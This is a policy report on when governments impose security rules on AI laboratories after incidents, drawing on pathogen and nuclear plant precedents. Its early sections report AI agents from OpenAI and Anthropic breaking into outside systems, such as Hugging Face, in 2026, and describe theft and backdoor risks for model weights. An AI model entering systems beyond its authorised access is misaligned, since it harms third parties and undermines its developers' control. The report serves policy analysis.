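# How and when governments regulate security at AI laboratories after incidents

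## What security at an AI laboratory means and what governments can do about it

An AI laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many laws call such a company a "frontier developer". Security at a laboratory means preventing outsiders and disloyal employees from stealing or altering its models. It also means preventing the laboratory's own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, from breaking into other people's systems.

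Governments already regulate security at pathogen laboratories, nuclear plants, chemical plants, power grids and pipelines, where a lapse can hurt the public. They have rarely done so before something went wrong. After an incident, the first binding rule (a legal requirement with penalties for companies that break it) has taken from three weeks to more than five years. It is unclear whether an incident at an AI laboratory that fell well short of a catastrophe would lead to binding rules, what form they would take, and whether they would last.

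### Model weights, theft and containment failure

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Training a leading model takes specialised staff, huge computing facilities and billions of dollars. A thief gets much of the result without paying for any of that, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news account, explains.

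A thief can also run the model without its safeguards. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of those measures works on a stolen copy in someone else's data centre, and the company cannot recall it.

Laboratories hold other secrets too. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other officials, it said the danger was not immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's concern that an adversary who stole those discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

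Theft means that outsiders or insiders copy weights or secrets without permission. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists nine categories of attack. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others require a state or a similarly capable attacker. Examples include reading signals that leak from hardware, placing a spy among job applicants, and staging an armed break-in. An intruder who gains access to a model could alter it instead of copying it, for example by planting a backdoor for later use.

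In a containment failure, by contrast, the laboratory's own agent enters systems it was not authorised to enter. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a mistake in a test environment run by another firm. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and the faulty configuration let the models reach the internet.

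Outsiders are more likely to notice a containment failure than a theft. After a theft, the company still has everything it had before, and the only trace may be a few lines in a log. A containment failure has a victim outside the company, who may well detect the intrusion and has every reason to complain.

### RAND's five security levels and where the laboratories stand

The usual yardstick for protection against theft comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* its researchers, Nevo among them, described five security levels, each tied to the attacker it should stop:

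- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of states with leading cyber capabilities.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends more on how much the attacker will spend on this one target than on who the attacker is.

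On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at SL3 or just below it. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, went further and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives her remarks in full. OpenAI responded that model security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, according to Newsit.

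Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a precise rating, but Anthropic had published much the same assessment of itself in August, in a risk report covering February to July 2026. The blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the appendix on weights. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. That description roughly matches SL3, or perhaps falls slightly below it, since SL3 includes insiders.

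Anthropic also expected its models to become harder to protect. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, and attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. As the company blocks easier ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training a copy on its answers, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic has narrowed the range of attackers it promises to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, sets out which safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" security standard to a released model, Anthropic amended a footnote to that policy. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders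 and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, and it may have been one in practice, but no outside authority had to approve it.

RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its weights but not how well it contains AI agents. This limit matters a good deal for the events of 2026, because a laboratory could reach SL5 and still run a badly configured test from which an agent gets out.

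### Why a company may spend too little on security

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but he gives two reasons why they will still spend less on security than the public would want.

One reason AI companies may spend too little on security is that most of the harm from a breach falls on other people. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everybody else $90 billion, and that a $500 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. The programme would save the company $200 million in expected losses, which is less than its price. Counting everyone's losses, it would save $2 billion, four times its price. Even a careful, well-informed company will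 therefore reject the programme if it considers only its own losses.

The other reason is competition. Strong protection means cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers closely and letting fewer employees near the model. Rosen told the Financial Times that such steps would slow the companies down at a real economic cost, according to UDN. A laboratory that accepts the delay alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy had committed the company to bring the risks from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". That passage concerns safety measures in general, and Anthropic was also justifying the loosening of its own promise, but it is still a leading laboratory's public explanation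 of why it would not act alone.

The opposing view is that companies already have enough reason to secure their models. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributes this view to the laboratories and their lobbyists, policymakers who put innovation first, and some conservatives, and argues against it. Its proponents hold that companies want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese dominance, so onerous rules would add little except delay. They also hold that the United States can rely on export controls to slow China and on its own companies to stay ahead.

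There is something to this. Weights that cost billions to produce are about as valuable as corporate property gets, and the owner is the first to suffer if a competitor obtains them. The companies have in fact built up their defences. A former member of Anthropic's security team recalls, in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that in 2022 the whole team was two people working part time. By August 2026 Anthropic could list ten controls on its weights, among them limits on how fast data can leave its network, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hardware security keys. (It redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.)

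Arnold replies that a commercial company cannot be expected to hold off a determined state. He wants the riskiest models under something close to military security, with audited data centres and vetted staff. His point is partly about incentives and partly about ability, and either could explain why the laboratories are near SL3. Companies may defend themselves only against the thieves who threaten their business, or SL5 may be out of reach for now. Nevo thinks that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and doubts that anyone will build one without government support.

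The remedy depends on whether the companies are unwilling or unable to improve their security. If they are unwilling, a legal requirement gives them a reason to act. If they are unable, a requirement alone leads to widespread violations or a halt in the work, so they need help first. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen stressed what the government would have to supply, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Both are probably right, but about different security levels. Moving from today's protections to a solid SL3 seems to be a matter of money and priorities, but moving from SL3 to SL5 seems to require more than that.

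### What counts as a moderate incident

A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would almost certainly bring new rules of some kind. It is harder to predict the response to a moderate incident, meaning a confirmed breach with real but limited harm and no mass casualties. This definition excludes a rumour of Chinese spies in a laboratory, because no breach has been confirmed, and a weakness that testers find and fix, because it has harmed nobody.

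The three intrusions that Anthropic reported in July 2026 fall just within the scope of this report. The company confirmed that its models had entered real systems without the owners' consent, but the damage was small.

An episode from April 2026 falls just outside the cases this report counts, because the breach was confirmed but caused no identifiable harm. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's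 core networks. The case would count if the contractors had taken customer records.

Theft of weights fits the definition less well. The copying is itself a harm because the company cannot undo it, so a confirmed theft qualifies from the first day. But the thief might do the worst damage with the model months later, so nobody could know on the day of discovery whether the incident would stay moderate.

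### What a government can do

The possible responses run, roughly, from weakest to strongest:

1. An inquiry. Legislators or officials ask questions, and publicity does most of the work. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US House, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic on its models' break-ins. From the company's earlier answers the letter drew out that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An inquiry can bring out facts like these, but it cannot make a company change its defences.
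2. A voluntary commitment. Companies promise to take certain measures, often at a government's request. They can agree within days, and no authority can enforce the promise as law.
3. A procurement condition. The government buys only from companies that meet its security standard. This works through contracts, and Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, point out its main gap: a developer that does not want federal business can ignore it.
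4. An order under existing powers. An agency uses legal authority that it already holds, so the legislature does not have to act. The order binds the companies it covers and can come quickly. Its reach depends on what lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the original statute, which was probably not AI.
5. A statute. The legislature creates new duties, and usually an authority to enforce them. A statute can cover every developer above some threshold, but it takes time and votes. Legislators who are unsure of it may add a sunset, a date on which the law expires unless they renew it.
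6. A licence. The company may not operate until an authority has approved its security, as with a nuclear power plant. Under an ordinary statute the regulator has to find a violation, whereas under a licence the company has to show in advance that it is fit to proceed.

The ranking is by kind of legal force, and individual cases may not follow it. For example, an emergency order with daily fines will change more at a company than a statute that asks for an annual report. A licence normally rests on a statute, so governments often introduce the last two together. Only the last three produce binding rules for unwilling companies.

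### Focusing events and policy windows

A standard account in political science of why incidents matter to policy comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that three things develop more or less separately: attention to problems, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including who holds office. Major change becomes likely during the short periods when the three come together, which he called "policy windows". People who have been promoting a proposal for years then attach it to the problem of the day. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window tends to close before anyone can write one. On this account, what happens after an incident depends a lot on which proposals were drafted before it.

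Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Birkland found that such events do not change policy on their own, and that much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use them. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers pressing for better preparation, while hurricanes had much less of one. A containment failure with a named victim fits the definition well, but a theft of model weights may not fit it at all, because the company could discover it months late and tell only officials, who might then classify what they know.

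## Dangerous pathogens: a plague order by mail in 1995 and the rules that followed

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by fax. The seller was the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris used what looked like a laboratory's letterhead, and ATCC shipped the vials. He then telephoned to complain about slow delivery, and the sales representative began to wonder whether he should have them.

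Senator Orrin Hatch said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1996) that police, FBI agents and emergency workers searched Harris's home and found nearly a dozen rifles, smoke grenades and blasting caps. He said the vials were in the glove compartment of Harris's car, still packed as ATCC had sent them. The bacteria were freeze-dried and harmless until revived with heat and water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. An Ohio health spokesman called the immediate threat to the public "probably minimal" in The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*.

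Harris harmed nobody, so his case falls just short of a moderate incident. It is still the clearest precedent for a small incident that led to a binding federal rule, and it suggests that governments may adopt such a rule even when an incident harms nobody.

### Why the purchase was barely illegal

Federal law did not forbid owning plague bacteria. Holding a biological agent for use as a weapon was a crime, but prosecutors had to prove the intended use. Burnham (1999) testified for the FBI in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* that Harris "had broken no law in possessing the agent".

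Buying the bacteria was almost as unrestricted. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had rules on how to package, label and transport infectious agents. CDC acknowledged in *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Infectious Agents* (1996) that these rules, last updated in 1980, did not restrict who could send or receive the agents. The only limits on buyers were those that sellers chose to impose. Hatch complained that the government controlled the interstate movement of plant and animal diseases more strictly than that of human ones.

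ATCC itself required a statement that a laboratory took responsibility for the shipment. Harris supplied one on behalf of a laboratory that did not exist, which made the order a fraud. Hatch told the Senate that the federal charges would not have been possible without that false statement.

Harris first faced a charge of receiving stolen property, and federal prosecutors later charged him with fraud. In April 1997 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and the government dropped two other counts of wire fraud and one of mail fraud, The Cincinnati Enquirer reported. The judge sentenced him to 18 months' probation and 200 hours of community service, and barred him from obtaining germs except at approved laboratories for a verified job. He also had to stop saying he worked for the CIA, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

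In February 1998, FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Harris again, with what they thought was deadly anthrax. The Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) reports that it was a nonlethal vaccine. The Justice Department moved to dismiss the new charges and pursued him for violating his probation (Justice Department, 1998).

### How the Harris case got into an anti-terrorism law

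Federal officials noticed the gap in the law quickly but were slow to close it. An interagency task force made recommendations in July 1995, two months after the order. A second task force was still working on a regulatory system in March 1996, when CDC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would not propose rules for at least six months. Hatch thought enforceable rules might be a year away.

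According to Hatch, CDC already had wide power to regulate agents that threaten human health and could have limited who possessed them. Yet CDC issued no rule under those powers in the ten months after the incident. On 6 March Hatch and three other senators wrote to the President to ask for emergency procedures. That month CDC asked suppliers to review requests more carefully, but compliance was voluntary.

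Members of both chambers introduced bills within a week of the hearing. The House's *Biological Weapons Enhanced Penalties Act of 1996* would have extended the existing weapons offence to cover attempts to acquire agents under false pretences. Hatch's bill, introduced on 12 March with five co-sponsors from both parties, went further. It would have required the health secretary to regulate transfers and issue interim rules within 90 days.

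Hatch introduced his bill at a good time, because Congress was completing a large anti-terrorism law in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people in April 1995, the month before Harris placed his order. Two days after Hatch introduced his bill, the House passed its version of that law, the *Effective Death Penalty and Public Safety Act of 1996* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1996). The Senate took up the final text in April, days before the first anniversary of the bombing, and one speaker called this "a particularly relevant time" for the debate (Congressional Record, 1996). The *Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996* (U.S. Congress, 1996) became law on 24 April. According to *Bioterrorism*, a law review comment (Dagen, 2000), Hatch's bill became part of the act. Section 511 covered transfers.

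The government's own history, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, describes section 511 as the result of Harris's mail order. That is a convincing explanation of what the section covered, because a truck bomb gave nobody a reason to regulate the sale of microbes. But the bombing, not the mail order, explains how the proposal became law in six weeks. It had given Congress a bill that was nearly certain to pass and to which the provision could be added.

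The bombing may have sped up regulation less than those six weeks suggest. Section 511 gave the health department 60 days to propose a rule and 120 days to finish it. CDC published its proposal on 10 June, 13 days early, but published the final rule on 24 October, two months late, which it blamed on complex issues and the need to consult other agencies. The rule took effect on 15 April 1997, about 13 months after Hatch had guessed that CDC might need another year if left to itself. If he was right, the statute saved no time. But CDC missed a deadline set by law, so it might have taken much longer than he guessed without one.

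Counting from Harris's order, the final rule took 17 months and its entry into force took 23.

### What the 1997 rule covered

The rule applied to "select agents", a list of viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that could do substantial harm to human health. CDC did not have to start the list from nothing. It began with agents whose export the government already controlled, then consulted professional groups and took public comments. The final version, CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), set up the following procedure for a transfer:

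1. Both laboratories register with CDC. Each certifies that it meets the safety standards for the agents it handles, and receives a registration number.
2. The laboratory that wants the agent completes a form stating what it wants, how much, and for what purpose. A senior manager or safety officer signs to confirm that the scientist works there and that the laboratory is suitable.
3. The supplier checks that the recipient's registration is valid, and only then ships the agent.
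4. The recipient confirms arrival within 36 hours. A copy of the form goes to a central repository that law enforcement can consult.

A false statement on the form carried up to five years in prison. Harris's invented laboratory would probably have failed at step 3, because CDC would have had no record of it.

The rule was mild, and most of the 67 written responses CDC received were favourable. CDC aimed to protect the public without burdening legitimate research or building a large federal structure. The rule largely exempted laboratories that used the agents only for diagnosis, as well as strains approved for vaccines.

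### What it missed

The rule's main gap was that it did not cover possession. Hatch's bill had said that "the transfer and possession" of dangerous agents should be regulated, but it required rules only on transfer. When commenters asked about possession, CDC replied that it was outside the final rule's scope. A laboratory with anthrax in its freezer on 15 April 1997 did not have to do anything under the rule until it sent some to someone else. Someone who grew a pathogen from a natural source did not have to register either.

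CDC advised laboratories to store agents where unauthorised people could not reach them, but it called this prudent practice and left the details to the laboratories. In May 1999 Rep. Fred Upton, who chaired a House subcommittee that reviewed the rule, pointed out that laboratories did not have to report a theft. His opening statement, in the House Commerce Committee's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), also cast doubt on compliance. About 120 facilities had registered, while officials had expected 200 to 300. CDC had inspected roughly a dozen of them and had ordered one to suspend work on a dangerous agent. Some laboratories may have stopped exchanging agents, so the low count does not prove that laboratories were breaking the rule. But CDC could not easily find out, because it regulated only transfers and would have had to catch a laboratory sending or receiving an agent.

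The FBI wanted to ban possession without a legitimate purpose. Burnham described the case of Thomas Leahy. Police found Leahy's basement laboratory in 1997 after he shot his stepson. Tests indicated that he had made ricin, a poison from castor beans, but prosecutors struggled to show that he meant to use it as a weapon. He pleaded guilty only after they added a charge over a different poison, which he had mixed with a solvent and put in a spray bottle.

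Rep. Bart Stupak argued against going further. He said scientists worked with these organisms mainly to protect the public from disease, and that infectious diseases killed over 100,000 Americans a year, far more than terrorists ever had. He warned that if the government treated every such laboratory like a nuclear weapons site, some would drop the work. He also doubted that CDC wanted to police laboratories it relied on as scientific partners. His warning about burdens was fair, and later complaints from researchers partly supported it, but it applied less well to the modest step of making people register what they held.

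By then the Clinton administration had proposed to criminalise unauthorised possession and to require background checks. According to Dagen, the Justice Department was drafting a bill. More than two years later, such possession was still legal. Even an uncontested change took nearly two years. CDC's *Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (2001) records that the agency proposed new security standards for registered laboratories in October 1999, received no comments, and adopted them on 31 August 2001. Upton had called the history of policy in this area "one of reaction to bad events" and had hoped to break the pattern.

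### The anthrax letters and the laws of 2001 and 2002

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Cleaning the contaminated offices cost more than $23 million. Redhead, Vogt and Tiemann (2002) noted in *Bioterrorism*, a Congressional Research Service report, that the attacks were small compared with the scenarios experts had imagined but still strained the public health system.

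Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within three weeks of the first death, and it was signed on 26 October 2001. Section 817 added an offence that the U.S. Code (2010) lists under its original title, "Possession by restricted persons". It barred people with serious criminal records, citizens of countries on the US list of terrorism sponsors and several other groups from holding select agents. Section 817 also made it a crime for anyone to hold an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner planned to use it as a weapon.

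A broader statute, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, followed on 12 June 2002. It required anyone who possessed, used or transferred select agents to register. CDC published an interim rule in December (Federal Register, 2002). Unlike the 1997 rule it replaced, the interim rule covered possession and use as well as transfer, and it required security risk assessments, in which the FBI checks people against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Registered laboratories also had to write security plans, report thefts and losses, and admit government inspectors. The Department of Agriculture issued parallel rules for animal and plant diseases. CDC finalized its rule in March 2005 (Federal Register, 2005).

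The anthrax letters were only part of the reason Congress acted in 2001. September 11 had already revived the subject, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a registration bill on 3 October, one day before officials announced the first anthrax case. In their statement on the bill, the committee's Democrats objected that it was still "perfectly legal for anyone to possess these select agents". The Clinton administration had proposed a possession offence and background checks in 1999. Congress could legislate quickly in 2001 partly because others had spent several years working out what to put in the law, which is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

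It is less clear whether the new rules addressed what had gone wrong. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. That conclusion is open to dispute, because a National Academies committee judged in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with a legitimate reason to hold anthrax, and neither registration nor a ban on restricted persons would have stopped him. Ivins kept his access for years after the background checks began.

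The 1997 rule closely matched the way Harris ordered the plague bacteria and covered little else. The 2002 rules covered far more, but they might not have prevented the attack that prompted them.

### Costs to research

Scientists complained about the programme from the start. The Scientist's *Senate tweaks bioterror regs* reports their objections that red tape held up research and international collaboration, and that states' own preparations were hampered because they could not find out which agents laboratories were studying. Researchers also thought the list was crude, because restrictions meant for the smallpox virus also covered vaccinia, a related virus that is not dangerous in the same way.

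In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how much research the country lost because of the rules. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola with publications on a bacterium outside the programme. The number of papers on the restricted agents did not fall, but they estimated that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Some of that rise may have come from the large increase in funding after 2001, which also paid for buildings and newcomers to the field. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that the research became more expensive than that the rules alone caused the increase.

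In 2003, federal prosecutors charged Thomas Butler, a leading plague researcher at Texas Tech University, with smuggling plague samples, transporting them improperly and lying to the FBI. They later added charges of theft and fraud. A jury acquitted him of the smuggling and of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 of 69 counts, most of which concerned money. He received two years in prison, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Harris had received probation, but the two men's offences were too different for a fair comparison of the sentences. Butler's case could still easily discourage scientists from working on plague.

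In 2009 the National Academies recommended grading select agents by risk, so that the most dangerous would get the strictest security. The government did so in 2012 in a Federal Register rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*. To guard against insiders, the rule required closer screening and continuing assessment of people who handle agents in the new top tier, which includes anthrax. It also added the SARS, Chapare and Lujo viruses to the list and gave laboratories that held them two months to notify CDC.

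### Later lapses and the programme's survival

Some of the worst failures under the wider rules occurred in the government's own laboratories. In June 2014 CDC scientists wrongly believed they had killed samples of anthrax and sent them to colleagues who lacked the equipment to handle them safely. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In July workers found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. Nobody had declared the vials, and they had gone unnoticed for more than a decade under a system that depends on laboratories knowing what they have. The next year the Defense Department disclosed that an Army facility in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax, which it believed was dead, to nearly 200 laboratories.

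These were mostly safety failures rather than thefts, and none killed anyone. They showed that even with registration, vetting and inspection in place, a laboratory could misjudge what was in a test tube. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2017 that the programme was not independent enough. CDC and the Department of Agriculture ran it, and both also ran laboratories that it regulated. They had arranged to inspect each other's laboratories, which reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

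Registration, background checks and inspections nevertheless remain the core of the programme in 2026, three decades after section 511. The programme's funding authorisation expired at one point, but the duty to register remained in force. Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed extending the authorisation for five years. The 2002 law required officials to review the list of agents every two years, so they can add or drop organisms without a new statute or incident.

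## Nuclear power plants: the 1993 intrusion at Three Mile Island

CDC regulated the sale of pathogens only after Congress told it to, whereas nuclear power already had a regulator that was used to issuing security rules. Every US nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can attach security conditions to the licence and change them later. In 1994, after an intrusion that hurt nobody, the NRC required every plant to install vehicle barriers, which it had declined to do several times since the 1970s.

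### The intrusion

At 6:53 a.m. on Sunday 7 February 1993, a man drove a station wagon into the entrance of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where one of the two reactors had partly melted down in 1979. The other reactor was running at full power. According to *Three Mile Island Intruder* (Lochbaum, 2018), the car belonged to the driver's mother, and he had recently left a hospital after treatment for mental health problems.

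The intruder drove past the guard house in the exit lane at 35 to 40 miles an hour and broke through the gate of the protected area, the fenced zone around the reactor buildings. He drove another 189 feet and crashed through the metal door of the turbine building. The plant declared a site area emergency, the second most serious of four levels. Searchers took more than four hours to find him, unarmed, in a small space under some pipes. An Army bomb disposal unit did not report finding a bomb. The crash damaged a steam line and some supporting equipment, but the safety systems still worked.

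The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Unauthorized Forced Entry into the Protected Area at Three Mile Island* (1993) describes problems with the plant's response. Staff locked the control room's fire doors, as their procedure required, which cut off the people inside from colleagues and equipment they needed for the emergency plan. The telephones reserved for emergency calls were behind the same doors. Another precaution cancelled so many key cards that only one member of the operating crew could still enter the plant's vital areas. But the main gap was in the NRC's own rules, which did not specifically require a plant to stop a vehicle from forcing its way in.

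Nineteen days later, on 26 February, a van bomb exploded under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. (The NRC's rule gives the date as the 25th.)

### Why the NRC changed its mind

The NRC's first proposals for security at power plants, in the mid-1970s, included vehicle barriers, but the commissioners left them out. When they reconsidered in 1986, they accepted that a chain-link fence would not stop a car, but thought that armed guards would respond quickly enough to limit what intruders could do. In June 1988, after studying car bombings in the Middle East, they asked only for contingency plans. In June 1991 they rejected a petition to make plants defend against truck bombs, partly because the United States had suffered only one such attack, in 1970, and nobody had ever aimed one at a nuclear site.

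The New York bombing undermined much of that reasoning by showing that a group could build a large bomb inside the country, from materials on the open market, without anyone noticing. On 29 June 1993 the commissioners told their staff to write a vehicle rule (Taylor, 1994, *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73*). The NRC proposed the rule on 4 November and published the final version, *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1994), on 1 August 1994, just under 18 months after the intrusion.

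It is hard to say how much each event contributed. The NRC maintained that the intrusion alone justified barriers, but it had known since at least 1986 that a car could get through the fence, and it cited both events as its reasons for moving quickly. The intrusion probably determined what the rule covered, and the bombing made the danger look serious enough to act on. The Oklahoma City bombing played a similar part in the Harris case two years later.

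The NRC also had less work to do than a regulator starting from nothing, because it had been analysing vehicle barriers for more than 15 years and needed no new statute.

### What the industry objected to

The operators' main trade group agreed that keeping vehicles out was sensible, but thought the proposal too cautious and the deadlines too short. Other commenters opposed the rule outright, arguing that two isolated events did not justify it and that the FBI did not believe the threat had grown. The NRC had found no sign that anyone was planning a vehicle attack on an American nuclear plant.

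The NRC can impose a new requirement on existing plants regardless of cost if the requirement is needed for "adequate protection" of the public. Otherwise it has to show that the change would substantially increase safety at a justified cost. Because the NRC had found no actual threat, it relied on the second test, and the industry asked how it could call the increase substantial without estimating the probability of an attack. In December 1993 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety raised the same concern and criticised the hurried schedule, though four members considered the rule prudent.

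The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that nobody could honestly estimate that probability, because terrorist attacks do not follow a measurable rate as metal fatigue does. Instead, it assumed that someone would try to damage a particular plant with a vehicle bomb in the worst possible places, and calculated the consequences. On that assumption, the bomb's contribution to the risk of core damage could be high. Any rule on the theft of model weights would face the same difficulty, because a regulator could describe the damage much more easily than estimate the odds.

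The costs were modest for the industry. The NRC estimated that most sites would pay between $290,000 and about $3 million, and that more difficult sites would pay up to $3.7 million. Even if all of the roughly 67 sites had paid $3.7 million, the total would have been under $250 million.

The industry won some concessions. The NRC gave plants 18 months to install barriers instead of 360 days. A plant could also propose cheaper protection against bombs if full protection cost more than it was worth, but still had to keep vehicles out. The final deadline was 29 February 1996, just over three years after the intrusion.

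### The design basis threat

The NRC sets its security standard with the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. Operators can therefore know when they have done enough, which makes the standard easier to enforce than a rule that only told plants to be secure. The 1994 rule added four-wheel-drive vehicles to the description, both as transport for attackers and their equipment and as vehicle bombs. The description already included an insider, who could be an employee in any position.

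The NRC based the new vehicle threat on several hundred bombings around the world over about a decade. It discloses details such as the size of the bomb only to those who need them. It also sets the design basis threat somewhat above its estimate of the current danger, because a threat may appear faster than a plant can build defences against it.

The description has expanded since then. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an insider. It also describes bombs carried by boat.

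The NRC tests plants with mock attacks (force-on-force exercises). Mock attackers who match the design basis threat try to reach equipment whose loss could cause a release of radiation, while the plant's guards try to stop them. An exercise can reveal weaknesses that a paperwork review would miss. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, at first every eight years at each plant and every three years after September 11, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

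RAND's security levels work in a similar way, but they do not oblige anyone to reach a particular level or submit to a test.

### Who defends against an enemy state

Under a September 1967 regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, nuclear operators do not have to design plants to withstand attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States". The rule arose from a dispute over whether a proposed reactor should be able to survive a missile attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, reasoned that national defence was the military's job and that a civilian company could not protect itself against the full range of modern weapons. It also thought that judging whether another country would attack was speculative and would require secret information.

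In 1993 and 1994 the industry tried to use this exemption against the vehicle rule, arguing that a truck bomb counted as an attack by an enemy of the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disagreed. It said that Americans with no foreign backing could obtain the truck, the explosives and the knowledge, and that building a barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile. In effect, the NRC considered the method of attack and whether a company could reasonably resist it, and did not treat the possible involvement of a foreign state as decisive.

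The choice between these two approaches would matter a great deal for an AI laboratory. An exemption for anything done by a foreign state would remove the laboratory's duty to defend its model weights against the most capable thieves. Anthropic set itself a somewhat similar limit in 2025, when it excluded all state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 standard. A foreign-state exemption would also be hard to apply, because a company often cannot tell who sent an intruder it finds in its network.

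An exemption based on method would work better. A laboratory would have to defend against attacks that use stolen passwords, unpatched software or bribed employees, whoever was behind them, because criminals use these methods too. The government would be responsible for attacks that only a state could carry out, such as an armed raid or secret tampering with hardware on its way to a data centre.

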